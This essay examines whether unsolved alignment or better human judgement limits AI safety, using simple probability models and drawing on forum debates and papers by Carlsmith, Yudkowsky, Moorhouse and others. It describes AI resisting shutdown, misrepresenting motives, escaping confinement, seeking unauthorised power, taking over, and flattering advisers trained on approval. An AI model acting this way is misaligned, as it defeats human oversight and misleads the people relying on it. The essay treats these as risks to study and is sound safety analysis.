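# Is unsolved technical alignment the binding constraint on AI safety, or would better human judgement help first?

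## What are the two sides arguing about?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns whether people could control systems more capable than themselves, which nobody has built yet. Researchers who agree that the danger is real disagree about what humanity most lacks for dealing with it. Some think it is good judgement. In their view, the companies and governments steering AI development do not see clearly what they are doing and cannot agree on what to do instead. Others answer that no amount of judgement will help until there is a reliable method for making a very powerful system do what its makers intend. The first group replies that people with good judgement would not build such a system without that method.

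### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is powerful and nobody is supervising it. Video feeds already show why this is difficult. The company running a feed would like to show people videos they are glad to have watched, but gladness is hard to measure, so engineers train the recommender on clicks and viewing time. If quarrels and cliffhangers keep people watching until two in the morning, the feed fills up with them, even though those people wish the next day that they had gone to bed. The system is doing what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor measure of what the company intended. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, Forethought's series on AI tools for better reasoning, includes a proposal for recommenders that aim at users' long-term endorsement instead of short-term engagement.

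Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task that matters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic and whose essays supply much of the vocabulary for this debate, sets the bar slightly higher. A superintelligence, for Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is far better than any human expert at basically every task where such superiority is possible. (Noughts and crosses does not count.)

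Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Carlsmith lists behaviour that would lead there, such as an AI resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives, trying to escape from the computers that confine it, or gathering resources that nobody authorised. Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with quite different aims could all have an incentive to behave this way. Many systems with unrelated aims could together push people aside, without any one of them directing the rest. Carlsmith does not count it as loss of control when a society knowingly hands power to machines.

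Alignment methods are reliable if they work on systems more capable than people and there are grounds for believing this before failure is irreversible. Developers do shape the behaviour of today's systems, but their techniques rely on human supervision, which an older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, gives as the reason why aligning superhuman systems remains "a real, unsolved problem". Someone who can tell whether a chatbot has summarised a letter fairly cannot tell whether a superhuman engineer's reactor design hides a flaw. Because the first failure could be irreversible, developers also cannot wait until they switch a system on to find out whether their methods work. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people can build superintelligent agents and safely draw out their main benefits without losing control. This definition does not require the same techniques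 to work for ever or on still more powerful successors.

Judgement, or wisdom, is the ability of people and institutions to see what is at stake, choose well and coordinate on the choice. When Owen Cotton-Barratt announced an essay competition on the automation of wisdom in 2024, he described wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. His example of the opposite is a plan in which each clever step follows soundly from the one before, but the plan as a whole ends up working against its original purpose. The definition includes coordination because sensible people can still fail as a group. For example, two laboratories may both prefer to go slowly, but both hurry because each expects the other to.

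### The case that judgement is the scarce factor

The boldest statement of this case came out of that competition. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong argues that the leading AI laboratories are pursuing the wrong goal. They hope to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system then improves itself further. Leong would have them aim for a "wisdom explosion", in which good judgement leads to better judgement. He prefers that this happen in a cluster of cooperating organisations, with people and AI advisers making each other wiser, rather than inside a single machine.

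The argument is about who gains from each kind of technology. AI capabilities spread because developers release models openly, researchers build careers on publishing, and espionage is hard to prevent. Once rivals have caught up, the leaders must race to stay ahead. Racing helps reckless actors, who gain resources by moving fast, while responsible actors need time to work out how to act responsibly. Attackers need to succeed only once, and governments adapt too slowly to help. In Leong's account, wisdom technology instead favours responsible actors. Reckless actors are less likely to want it and would do badly if they tried to build it, because the human operators are part of the system and a foolish operator is a poor starting point. A reckless actor who somehow succeeded might come to recognise their own recklessness. Wisdom also compounds, since a wiser person is better at telling good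 advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions need questioning.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the judges gave Leong $4,000, from a field of 90 entries, for this essay and a companion piece. But the essay is an outline that deliberately leaves "wisdom" loosely defined and defers most of the supporting argument to later posts. The hope that a wisdom explosion could come first depends on wisdom needing less raw cognitive power than intelligence. Leong concedes that OpenAI's o1, a model that performs better when it computes for longer before answering, made this less likely, and that intelligence is easier to train because it can be practised on problems with known solutions. The diagnosis that competition rewards speed, with no comparable reward for care, holds even if a wisdom explosion never happens.

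A more cautious version of the case doesn't depend on an explosion. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025, starts from past human errors. Institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19, and rushed into wars that every party later regretted. Advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so people would have to make decisions in months that once took years, and with more at stake.

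The profile proposes building AI tools that improve human decisions, and building them early. Some would help people find out what is true or likely, such as fact checkers and forecasting systems. Others would help groups cooperate, such as negotiation software that searches thousands of possible bargains for one that suits everybody, or systems that verify whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. 80,000 Hours puts great weight on timing. The technology behind mRNA vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020, and a similar delay with these tools could be harmful. If verification tools came a few months sooner, governments might be able to agree on safety commitments before anyone builds a dangerous system.

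80,000 Hours also responds to three objections in its profile: companies may build these tools anyway for profit; the work may hasten dangerous capabilities, since a system that forecasts well is closer to one that plans well; and bad actors can use better forecasts too. Its answers are reasonable, but it acknowledges that they mostly rest on guesses, for instance that truly malicious actors are uncommon. It would like to see a few hundred more people in the field and rates the work only "sometimes recommended". Leong's proposal and this one would both use AI to improve human judgement, so supporters of both must eventually explain why anyone should trust the AI's advice.

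### The claim and the reply

The alignment-first claim is that better judgement does not make AI safer until reliable alignment methods exist. People who hold this view can accept everything said above about human folly, but they argue that judgement only helps people choose among the options they already have. If the wisest people alive ran a superintelligence project, they would understand the danger better, but they would have no technique that foolish people lacked, and the system would behave the same way. On this view, refusing to build the system is not a lasting option either, because knowledge spreads, the prize is enormous, and one developer who goes ahead is enough. Alignment is therefore the binding constraint, the factor that limits the result, and improving other factors changes little or nothing until alignment improves. Greg Colbourn raised an objection of this kind in a March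 2025 comment on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper that urges preparation for much besides alignment. He wrote that the paper assumes that aligning or controlling superintelligence is possible in the first place.

The slow-down reply is that actors with good judgement would hold back dangerous systems until reliable alignment methods exist. Judgement cannot replace those methods, but it can lead people to wait for them, just as an engineer who cannot yet make a bridge safe can keep it closed. Judgement would therefore protect people in the period when, according to the alignment-first claim, it has no value, and would give researchers time to look for the methods. In an essay of March 2026, Carlsmith expects that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would use a good deal of restraint in building advanced AI. This protection depends on enough actors having good judgement,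 since one prudent laboratory among several reckless ones cannot protect anyone for long. The slow-down reply is compatible with continued technical research, and Carlsmith explicitly disagrees with campaigners who would abandon it.

Much confusion comes from conflating a strict and a moderate version of the alignment-first claim. The strict version holds that better judgement doesn't help at all without reliable alignment methods. The moderate version holds that it helps, but much less than progress on alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding loss of control, and a donor can spend a fixed sum on either judgement or alignment research. If the strict version is right, spending it on judgement leaves the chance at 50%. If the moderate version is right, spending it on judgement might raise the chance to 51%, while spending it on alignment research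 would raise it to 60%.

The strict and moderate versions call for different kinds of argument. One realistic case in which better judgement averts a disaster before alignment methods arrive is enough to refute the strict version, but not the moderate one. The moderate version depends on tractability, meaning how much progress on a problem a given amount of extra effort produces, and logic alone can't settle that. The priorities of 80,000 Hours are consistent with the moderate version, since the organisation lists power-seeking AI among its "core problems" and AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities". But it attributes its caution about decision-making tools to the field's immaturity and to uncertainty about which projects would help, and does not argue that alignment has to come first. Some writers doubt that alignment progress is a clear gain. Michael Nielsen (2025),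 in *ASI existential risk*, locates the danger in the power that artificial superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system goes rogue, and warns that alignment work can bring that power closer.

### Where each kind of work acts

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model that shows where the two sides part. Treat the power of AI systems as a single quantity. Each developer has a capability frontier, *C*, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, *S*, the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer stays out of danger as long as *C* ≤ *S*. Three "security factors" help to keep it there:

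- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It raises *S*.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. It estimates where *C* and *S* lie, and where the next step would put them.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it. It keeps *C* from passing *S*.

Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). Without the lamp, they can't reach the far end of the cave, but they can stay alive if they see the slime and stop.

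Alignment research is one part of safety progress. Carlsmith's first example of safety progress is controlling what an AI system is motivated to do, but he also includes limiting what a misbehaving system could do, for instance by securing the computers it runs on or hardening the outside world against attack.

Better judgement helps mainly with risk evaluation and capability restraint. A government needs it to interpret a worrying test result honestly when there is money to be made by downplaying it, and rival developers need it to reach an agreement and keep it. Of the tools in the 80,000 Hours profile, forecasting systems help with risk evaluation, while negotiation and verification systems help with restraint. Carlsmith puts wisdom, prudence, sound institutions and the general quality of public discussion in a fourth category, "backdrop capacity", which indirectly supports all three factors.

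The division is imperfect. Reliable alignment methods, as defined above, include grounds for believing that the techniques work, and gathering those grounds is partly risk evaluation. Carlsmith notes that making a system safe and knowing whether it is safe are closely tied. Better judgement can also contribute to safety progress indirectly, since a well-run laboratory would put more people on alignment and choose its research bets better. Even so, the model makes the disagreement fairly precise. Both sides agree that *S* currently falls short of superintelligence and that wisdom alone will not raise it that far. They disagree about whether better judgement could hold *C* below *S*, for every developer that matters, for as long as the research takes.

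## Does unsolved alignment make better judgement useless?

People who hold the alignment-first claim think AI developers are in a similar position to a surgeon in 1800. Even if the surgeon was kind, careful and learned, a patient whose abdomen he opened would probably die of infection, because he lacked antisepsis and caring more about the patient would not have provided it. Developers who sincerely want a superintelligence to serve humanity still need to know which training procedure produces such a system, and how to check the result when the system can outthink its examiners.

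### Good intentions are not a method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn about superintelligence, gave the harshest version of this view in a forum comment. In June 2022 a new research group in Prague had announced that it would study alignment at many "interfaces", meaning boundaries between two systems with different goals, such as developers and their AI, or governments and AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that the boundary between developers and a single AI is vastly harder and more lethal than the rest, and different in kind. He agreed that an employee selling a laboratory's code to China would be a disastrous security failure, but argued that the skills that prevent it have nothing in common with those needed to build a machine that doesn't destroy the world.

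He went on to say that AI governance cannot work "without a technical solution nobody has". At best it could leave institutions better placed to handle a technical miracle if one came along. Nobody knows how to make progress on the technical problem, he argued, so people move to problems that look less hopeless, such as getting a laboratory's staff to cooperate or writing papers that politicians will ignore.

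Much of this is hard to dispute. A treaty negotiator is no closer than anyone else to knowing how to train a trustworthy superintelligence, but could still be useful before somebody finds out. The surgeon of 1800 could leave the abdomen shut, which required no antisepsis, and a colleague who talked him out of operating would have saved lives without knowing any surgery. To conclude that governance can't work, Yudkowsky also needed the premise that nobody can stop people from building the machine. He supplied it in his comment, where he called the idea of getting major governments on board so unrealistic that its advocates must be either ignorant of politics or merely moralising. The strict version of the alignment-first claim therefore rests on a political forecast as well as on the state of the engineering.

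The reply from the Prague group went after a different assumption. On Yudkowsky's picture, weak systems are harmless but no help with alignment, strong systems would help but kill everyone by default, and there is a cliff between them. The group expected change to be mostly continuous, so that people who got some of the oversight right could see the danger growing and slow down before the edge. It also asked whether it really makes no difference to the technical problem if 300 people work on it or 30,000. A society that took the danger seriously could pay for the larger number, so good judgement might influence even the part of the problem that Yudkowsky had walled off from it. (Another commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's reaction, doubted that continuity was the real point of disagreement.)

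Yudkowsky later stopped treating restraint as futile. Nine months after the Prague announcement, he called for a halt to AI development in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which TIME published on 29 March. He argues in one passage that people who can't tell whether they are creating a self-aware AI have no idea what they are doing and should stop. He may still have thought success very unlikely, since someone who gives a shutdown a one-in-fifty chance can reasonably demand it if every alternative looks worse. But nobody who thought that restraint achieves nothing until alignment is solved would demand a shutdown.

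### Failure at alignment cancels other successes

Alignment also differs from most problems in how much else depends on it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" that would arrive together if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. The list begins with AI takeover, the most complete form of loss of control, followed by highly destructive technologies, new ways to concentrate power, ways to lock in one set of values permanently, and the treatment of digital minds. They say little about takeover because they think others have covered it well, and they warn that a "single-issue voter on AI" is probably making a mistake.

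Greg Colbourn replied that takeover "trumps all the others because it is the default outcome". If AI systems seize control, people won't get to negotiate over the solar system's resources or draft rights for digital people, and preparing to do so will have been useless. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the other challenges depend on preventing takeover. They raise the objection in their own paper that if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges won't be relevant.

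In the discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse disputed the idea that a problem deserves nearly all the effort because it undermines all the others. He compared this to planning a wedding. A traffic accident on the way to the ceremony would ruin every other preparation, but that is no reason to spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. How much to spend also depends on how likely the failure is and how much extra spending would reduce that likelihood.

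Colbourn agreed that the analogy was stupid, because traffic accidents are rare. In his first version, one of the couple is stranded on Mars with no hope of escape, which would justify spending the entire budget on a rescue. In his improved version, one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars, and half the engineers and scientists on the guest list are convinced, for detailed technical reasons, that it is a death trap. Colbourn argued that the whole budget should then go on stopping the launch.

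Moorhouse replied that he had never meant to equate takeover with road accidents, only to show that a risk could end everything without justifying unlimited spending. Colbourn accepted this in the abstract but thought it added nothing when the risk is this large. Colbourn's first version shows why the point still matters. If there is no hope of escape, spending money on a rescue achieves nothing, however terrible it is to be stranded. His second version works better because the couple can still keep the rocket on the ground.

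### Sixty per cent against one per cent

Moorhouse also illustrated the disagreement with numbers. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another puts it at 1%, and they agree on how tractable each kind of work is and how many people are already doing it. Work against takeover is then 60 times as important to the first person as to the second, and work on everything else is about 0.4 times (40/99) as important.

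The 0.4 comes from the fact that other work pays off only if people keep control, which has a 40% chance in one person's view and a 99% chance in the other's. To see both effects together, suppose that a unit of effort against takeover removes one hundredth of whatever takeover risk there is, and that a unit of effort on other challenges makes the future one hundredth better, provided people are still in charge of it. Counting a good future as 100 points, the expected gains are:

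| Estimated chance of takeover | Gain from a unit of work against takeover | Gain from a unit of other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Moorhouse's two ratios come from comparing the first two rows, column by column. They show that the two people disagree enormously about the value of preventing takeover, but only by a factor of about two and a half about the value of everything else. Comparing the values within a row shows what each person should do. Someone at 60% gets one and a half times as much from a unit of work against takeover as from a unit of other work. That is a good reason to favour preventing takeover but not to abandon other work, especially since the best projects in any field tend to be funded first, so later money achieves less.

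Colbourn redid the calculation with his own estimate of about 90%. Preventing takeover becomes 90 times as important to him as to the person at 1%, and other work about a tenth (10/99) as important. By his own estimate, preventing takeover is nine times as important as other work. That would still leave some room for other work, but Colbourn argued that preparing for the challenges of superintelligence is redundant. He thinks the only workable way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence at all, in which case those challenges never arise. He attributes the 10% chance that things go well otherwise mostly to exotic factors that nobody can influence.

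Moorhouse doubted the 90% figure itself. He didn't think it obvious, before studying them at length, whether the arguments for very high risk or the sceptical counter-arguments were unsound. He also resisted the demand that sceptics describe how things would go well. In the 1970s there were plausible arguments that population growth would exhaust basic materials and cause a general collapse by 2000, and critics could not have named the particular inventions that would prevent it. Colbourn replied that those critics at least had sound theoretical arguments, whereas he knew of none for thinking that anyone can align or control a superintelligence. The two did not agree on this, and the table cannot settle it because the probability has to come from outside the table.

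A smaller dispute, over the word "default", matters more for the subject of judgement. Moorhouse reads "takeover is the default outcome" as "takeover is what happens if nobody takes specific countermeasures". He observes that it would be misleading to tell passengers that the default outcome of a road trip is that everybody dies, if this only means that they die if the driver never steers out of oncoming traffic. On this reading, a high default risk is a strong reason to take countermeasures.

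Colbourn's own remedy is a form of steering. He asked for a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligence, not for MacAskill and Moorhouse to put more people on alignment research. The moratorium would last until people can build superintelligence safely, or until the world has agreed on an alignment solution and collectively chooses to accept the remaining risk. This would take an enormous amount of collective judgement, because governments would have to recognise the danger, reach agreement and then enforce the agreement against each other. Colbourn starts from the premise that alignment is unsolved and perhaps unsolvable, so if alignment research were the only input that mattered, he would have had nothing to propose.

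### What makes a constraint binding

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and twelve wheels can finish six bicycles. Wheels are the binding constraint, because two more wheels would allow one more bicycle, while more frames would allow none. Economists call frames and wheels perfect complements because they are useful only together in a fixed proportion. Output equals the number of frames or half the number of wheels, whichever is smaller. The extra output gained by loosening a constraint slightly is its shadow price, so the shadow price of a frame here is zero. If the workshop had more than twenty wheels, frames would become the binding constraint and their shadow price would rise above zero.

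Other inputs can replace each other. A house with both a gas boiler and electric heaters can stay warm on either, so a gas shortage doesn't matter if there is plenty of electricity. Economists call such inputs perfect substitutes. Inputs can also multiply. If a message has to cross two radio links, its chance of arriving is the chance that the first link works times the chance that the second does. Each link limits how much the other can contribute, but improving either one helps as long as the other has some chance of working.

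The strict version of the alignment-first claim is that better judgement is useless without alignment. The slow-down reply treats the two more as substitutes. Which is right depends partly on the goal. Restraint can be enough if the goal is only to avoid losing control of superintelligence. If people also want its benefits, restraint can't replace alignment, because a society that never builds the system never gets them. Likewise, explorers in Carlsmith's cave can stay alive without a heat-lamp but can't reach the far end. Some of the people who call alignment the binding constraint may be assuming that the goal includes the benefits.

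### A worked model

The following model concerns only the avoidance of loss of control. It is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. It has three inputs:

- *a* is the chance that reliable alignment methods exist in time, meaning by the point at which somebody could otherwise build a superintelligence.
- *u* is the chance that builders use the methods properly, if the methods exist.
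- *w* is the chance that every builder refrains, if the methods do not exist.

The chance of safety, *S*, is then

*S* = *a*·*u* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

Here *S* is a probability, unrelated to the safety range in Carlsmith's model. The outcome is safe if the methods arrive and builders use them, or if the methods don't arrive and builders hold back. These cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add. Within each case, the inputs multiply, as with the radio links.

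Someone who is gloomy about alignment, moderately hopeful that developers would use a working method if they had one, and doubtful about restraint might set *a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.2. The methods route then contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the restraint route contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so *S* = 0.26. More than two thirds of that total comes from restraint, even though restraint has only a one-in-five chance of holding, because nine times out of ten there is no working alignment method to use.

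Raising *w* alone from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts *S* to 0.35, a gain of 0.09. Raising *a* alone from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts *S* to 0.32, a gain of 0.06. Raising *u* alone from 0.8 to 0.9 gains only 0.01, because *u* matters only in the one case in ten where there is a method to apply. In general, a small increase in *w* raises *S* by 1 − *a* times the increase, a small increase in *a* raises it by *u* − *w* times the increase, and a small increase in *u* raises it by *a* times the increase. The multiplier for *a* is a difference because every new case in which the methods exist replaces a case in which restraint might have worked anyway.

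With *u* and *w* held at 0.8 and 0.2, changing the outlook for alignment changes the comparison:

| Chance that methods exist (*a*) | Safety (*S*) | Gain from adding 0.1 to *w* | Gain from adding 0.1 to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Restraint is worth more the less likely it is that alignment methods will arrive in time. People usually argue the opposite, that because the alignment problem looks so bleak, nothing but alignment matters. But those who expect the methods to be missing have the most to gain from restraint, and Colbourn's call for a moratorium fits that pattern.

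Alignment is the binding constraint in the strict sense only if *w* is zero and no effort could ever raise it. When *w* is zero, the second term disappears and *S* = *a*·*u*, which can never be larger than *a*. With a one-in-ten chance of having the methods, humanity then has at most a one-in-ten chance of safety, however wise it becomes. But if *w* is zero today and could be raised, raising *w* can still help more than raising *a*. Suppose that nobody at present would hold back, so that *S* = 0.08. Adding 0.1 to *w* would increase *S* by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to *a* would increase it by 0.08. The claim that *w* can never be raised is about politics and competition, and it needs its own evidence.

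Even with *w* fixed at zero, better judgement would have a little value. Someone has to recognise that a method works, pay for it and refuse to cut corners under commercial pressure, so better judgement could raise *u* from 0.8 towards 1. Yudkowsky conceded that governance might put institutions in a better position to handle a technical miracle. In the gloomy example, though, the most this could add is 0.02.

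The three inputs are unlikely to move separately. A government or company that sees the danger more clearly would presumably be more willing to wait when it has no method, and more careful to use one when it has. If better judgement raises *u* and *w* by the same amount, *S* rises by that amount too, whatever *a* is. Adding 0.1 to both raises *S* from 0.26 to 0.36. Because judgement of this general kind helps whether or not the methods exist, its value does not have to depend on how the research turns out.

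### Equal steps need not cost equal effort

The next donation might still be better spent on alignment, because the model compares equal steps in probability and ignores their cost. A step of 0.1 in one input might cost a hundred times as much as a step of 0.1 in another. In the gloomy example, a step in *w* is worth one and a half times as much as a step in *a*, so alignment research is the better buy if its step costs less than two thirds as much. Suppose a billion dollars would raise *a* by 0.05 but *w* by only 0.01, because treaties are hard to get for reasons other than lack of money. Spending it on alignment would gain 0.03, and on restraint 0.009. The moderate version of the alignment-first claim would then be right by a wide margin, even though an equal step in restraint is worth more.

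Both sides of the price comparison have complications. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people point AI systems at a goal probably also helps them make the systems more capable, and that a science of AI would make the systems more powerful long before it solved alignment. If so, some of the money spent on raising *a* would also bring forward the date by which the methods have to be ready, which would lower *a* again. For spending on judgement, it is unclear how far any budget could raise *w* in practice. Moorhouse's point about weddings applies here too, because the size of a loss doesn't determine how much to spend until somebody estimates what the spending would achieve.

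### Would either one be enough?

Some people in this debate regard good governance and a technical solution as near-perfect substitutes. The argument appears in the comments under *Architects of Our Own Demise*, a 2023 post in which Roko called for people to stop developing AI and destroy the hardware. (He later added a note that he had significantly changed his mind.) Roko argued that to survive, humans had to both solve the technical problems of alignment and bring a world full of superhuman machines to a stable state in which people were still the main beneficiaries of civilisation.

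A commenter called Max H suggested that either a technical solution or competent global governance would mostly suffice without the other. A world governed well enough to indefinitely prevent anyone from building advanced AI, he thought, could probably solve many ordinary coordination problems too, and would prosper through other technology. With a complete technical solution, the people initially in control would probably be researchers at large laboratories, and he mostly trusted them to aim the AI at something good for humanity.

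In the model's terms, Max H assumes that *u* is close to 1. If *u* is set to 1, the formula becomes *S* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*), so people lose control only if both the research and the restraint fail. With *a* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, the chance of losing control is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and *S* is 0.28. Raising either *a* or *w* to 1 brings *S* to 1. So if *u* is 1, unsolved alignment doesn't make judgement useless, and perfect judgement would make unsolved alignment survivable.

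Most objections were to his trust in the researchers. One commenter said that without governance, everybody has to hope that the lead researcher turns down nearly infinite power. Roko expected the researchers to have about as much say over the use of superintelligence as physicists had over the hydrogen bomb, and described even controllable superintelligences as an invasive species that would displace people economically, politically and militarily. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted that a perfect solution to either problem might be enough, but he expected neither solution to be close to perfect, so he thought people would have to make do with poor solutions to both. Max H was closer to this view than his first comment suggests. He thought humanity was on course to solve neither problem, called the two worlds in which it solves one of them completely "probably weird hypotheticals", and wanted people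 to pursue both solutions as vigorously as possible.

Stephen Casper would put the weakness almost entirely in *u*. Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, points to nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy when its users want energy and reliably destroys cities when they want that. The technical problem is virtually solved, and the remaining danger is institutional. Casper expects AI to spread once it becomes transformative, so that some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless, and thinks current alignment techniques are more likely than not good enough already. Someone with that outlook might choose *a* = 0.8, *u* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.2, which gives *S* = 0.28. In that case a step of 0.1 in *u* gains 0.08, a step in *w* gains 0.02 and a step in *a* gains only 0.01. The total is nearly the same as in the gloomy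 example, but the most valuable thing to improve is how people use the methods they already have. (Casper also worries about harm from complex systems that no single actor controls, which the model leaves out.)

One commenter under the post thought this got the dependence backwards. The commenter argued that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so today's institutional difficulties will largely be obsolete once anyone can control or align very powerful AI. That would make *u* high whenever the methods exist, even if nobody improved human judgement first. Casper was not persuaded, and the argument helps little if the methods are missing.

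Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also replied to Casper, described the same structure as the model without using algebra. He wrote that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure the relevant parties follow them. These correspond to *w*, *a* and *u*, and Byrnes thinks all three are very hard. He rejects the idea that work on one competes with work on another. He noted that inventing better containment for dangerous viruses wasn't a waste of time just because some laboratories still use too little containment. He wants some people to make the equipment cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to use it, and others to argue against doing the research. He also disputed that alignment researchers ignore governance, citing MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, which had moved from technical alignment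 to governance.

Byrnes doubts that never building superintelligence is a real option, because "forever is a very long time". This is a fair objection to Max H's hope of indefinite restraint, and also to the formula, because *S* counts refraining as permanently safe. Builders who hold back for ten years and then lose patience should not count towards *w*, unless the methods exist by then.

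## Does good AI advice have to wait for alignment?

In the model above, better judgement matters most when nobody has a working alignment method. But many proposals for quickly improving judgement rely on AI tools such as forecasting systems, fact checkers and negotiation software, and Leong's relies on networks of people and AI advisers. If nobody can trust AI advice until researchers solve alignment, these tools will arrive too late for the period when people most need them.

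### The charge of circularity

The objection runs as follows:

1. Human institutions learn slowly and AI develops fast, so judgement will improve in time only if people get good advice from AI systems.
2. Such advice helps only if the system reliably informs people, even on questions where they can't check the answer.
3. Making a system do that is a form of alignment.
4. Nobody has reliable alignment methods.
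5. Judgement therefore can't improve in time unless alignment comes first.

Suppose a minister asks an AI system whether to let a company train a much more powerful one. The minister will feel better informed by the answer, but the system may have said what the minister hoped to hear because its developers trained it on users' approval, or it may have picked up aims of its own and given whichever answer serves them.

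Some hopes for AI advisers assume a great deal of trust. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, predicts that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, trusted advisers would warn nearly everyone. People would also know that everyone else had been warned, which would make it easier to agree to stop. This works only if the advisers use reliable methods for finding the truth, and if people and other advisers can trust their reasoning. Goldhaber admits that he assumes the advisers will give good answers. He also lists reasons for doubt, including that advisers may entrench what users already believe, that nobody may be able to validate the advice, and that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks.

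Steps 3 and 4 use different standards, which weakens the objection. Reliable alignment methods have to work on systems more capable than people, where the first failure may be irreversible. An AI adviser, such as a fact checker, can be of some use before superintelligence alignment is solved, because it can be much less capable than those systems and people can often recover from its mistakes.

### Could developers train for wisdom instead?

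One way out of the circle would be to make the machines themselves wise. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because values conflict or nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb, which can contradict each other, so people also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate their own thinking, to decide which rule fits the case. One of the paper's examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Current AI models are poor at metacognition and often invent an answer when they should admit they don't know.

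Johnson and colleagues suspect that wisdom may be necessary "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". They ask whose values an AI should be aligned with, given that people disagree, and why today's values should be the standard when values have changed so much in recent history. They would rather align AI systems with good ways of reasoning, such as a bias against actions that might cause harm according to any of several conflicting norms. They would also fit the systems into institutions that already reconcile competing interests.

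In a forum discussion of *Imagining and building wise machines*, Seth Herd objected that focusing on metacognition avoids the hard part of alignment. Metacognition helps an AI avoid doing what is wrong by its own standards, but it doesn't stop the AI from wanting things that people don't want. For example, learning to question first impressions and plan for failure makes a fraudster better at fraud. Herd acknowledged that his own earlier proposal for metacognitive checks in AI agents had the same gap, but he still saw a supporting role for such checks because they guard against some of the ways a system can end up with the wrong goal.

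Some evidence supports the opposite view. Johnson and colleagues report that people who are good at this kind of metacognition also care more about the common good, and they hope that wise AI would too. But they suggest one possible explanation is that serving the common good benefits even selfish people, as long as they deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. That explanation would offer little reassurance about a superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

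Training for wisdom also runs into an ordinary alignment problem. Developers usually score a model's answers and not the reasoning behind them, so a model can learn to sound wise without being wise. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model only when both its answer and its stated strategy are right. But they also note that models' explanations often don't match their actual reasoning, so a grader might reward a model for describing humility well, whether or not it had reasoned humbly.

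Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term, and Herd's objection has less force for such tools. Herd accepts that human institutions can limit weak systems, but he calls trying to limit superhuman ones a fool's errand and warns that the time between the two may be short.

### How reliable does an adviser have to be?

Satellite navigation helps drivers even though it is sometimes wrong, because a driver who is told to turn into a river can see the river and ignore the instruction. Nobody could override a mistake in this way if it were made by an autonomous superintelligence that can't be corrected. The following calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much difference the ability to override mistakes makes.

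Let *g* be the chance that a piece of advice is good, *h* the chance that people follow it if it is good, and *m* the chance that they follow it if it is bad. Count the benefit of following good advice as 1 and the loss from following bad advice as *L*. The average value of a piece of advice is then

*g*·*h* − (1 − *g*)·*m*·*L*

This is positive when *g*/(1 − *g*) is greater than *m*·*L*/*h*. For a system that acts by itself, "advice" means its own decisions. Nobody can refuse those decisions, so *h* and *m* are both 1.

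| Case | *h* | *m* | *L* | Share of advice that must be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible decision, people check the advice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 76% |
| Reversible decision, people follow all advice | 1 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Irreversible decision, people check the advice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Autonomous system that nobody can correct | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

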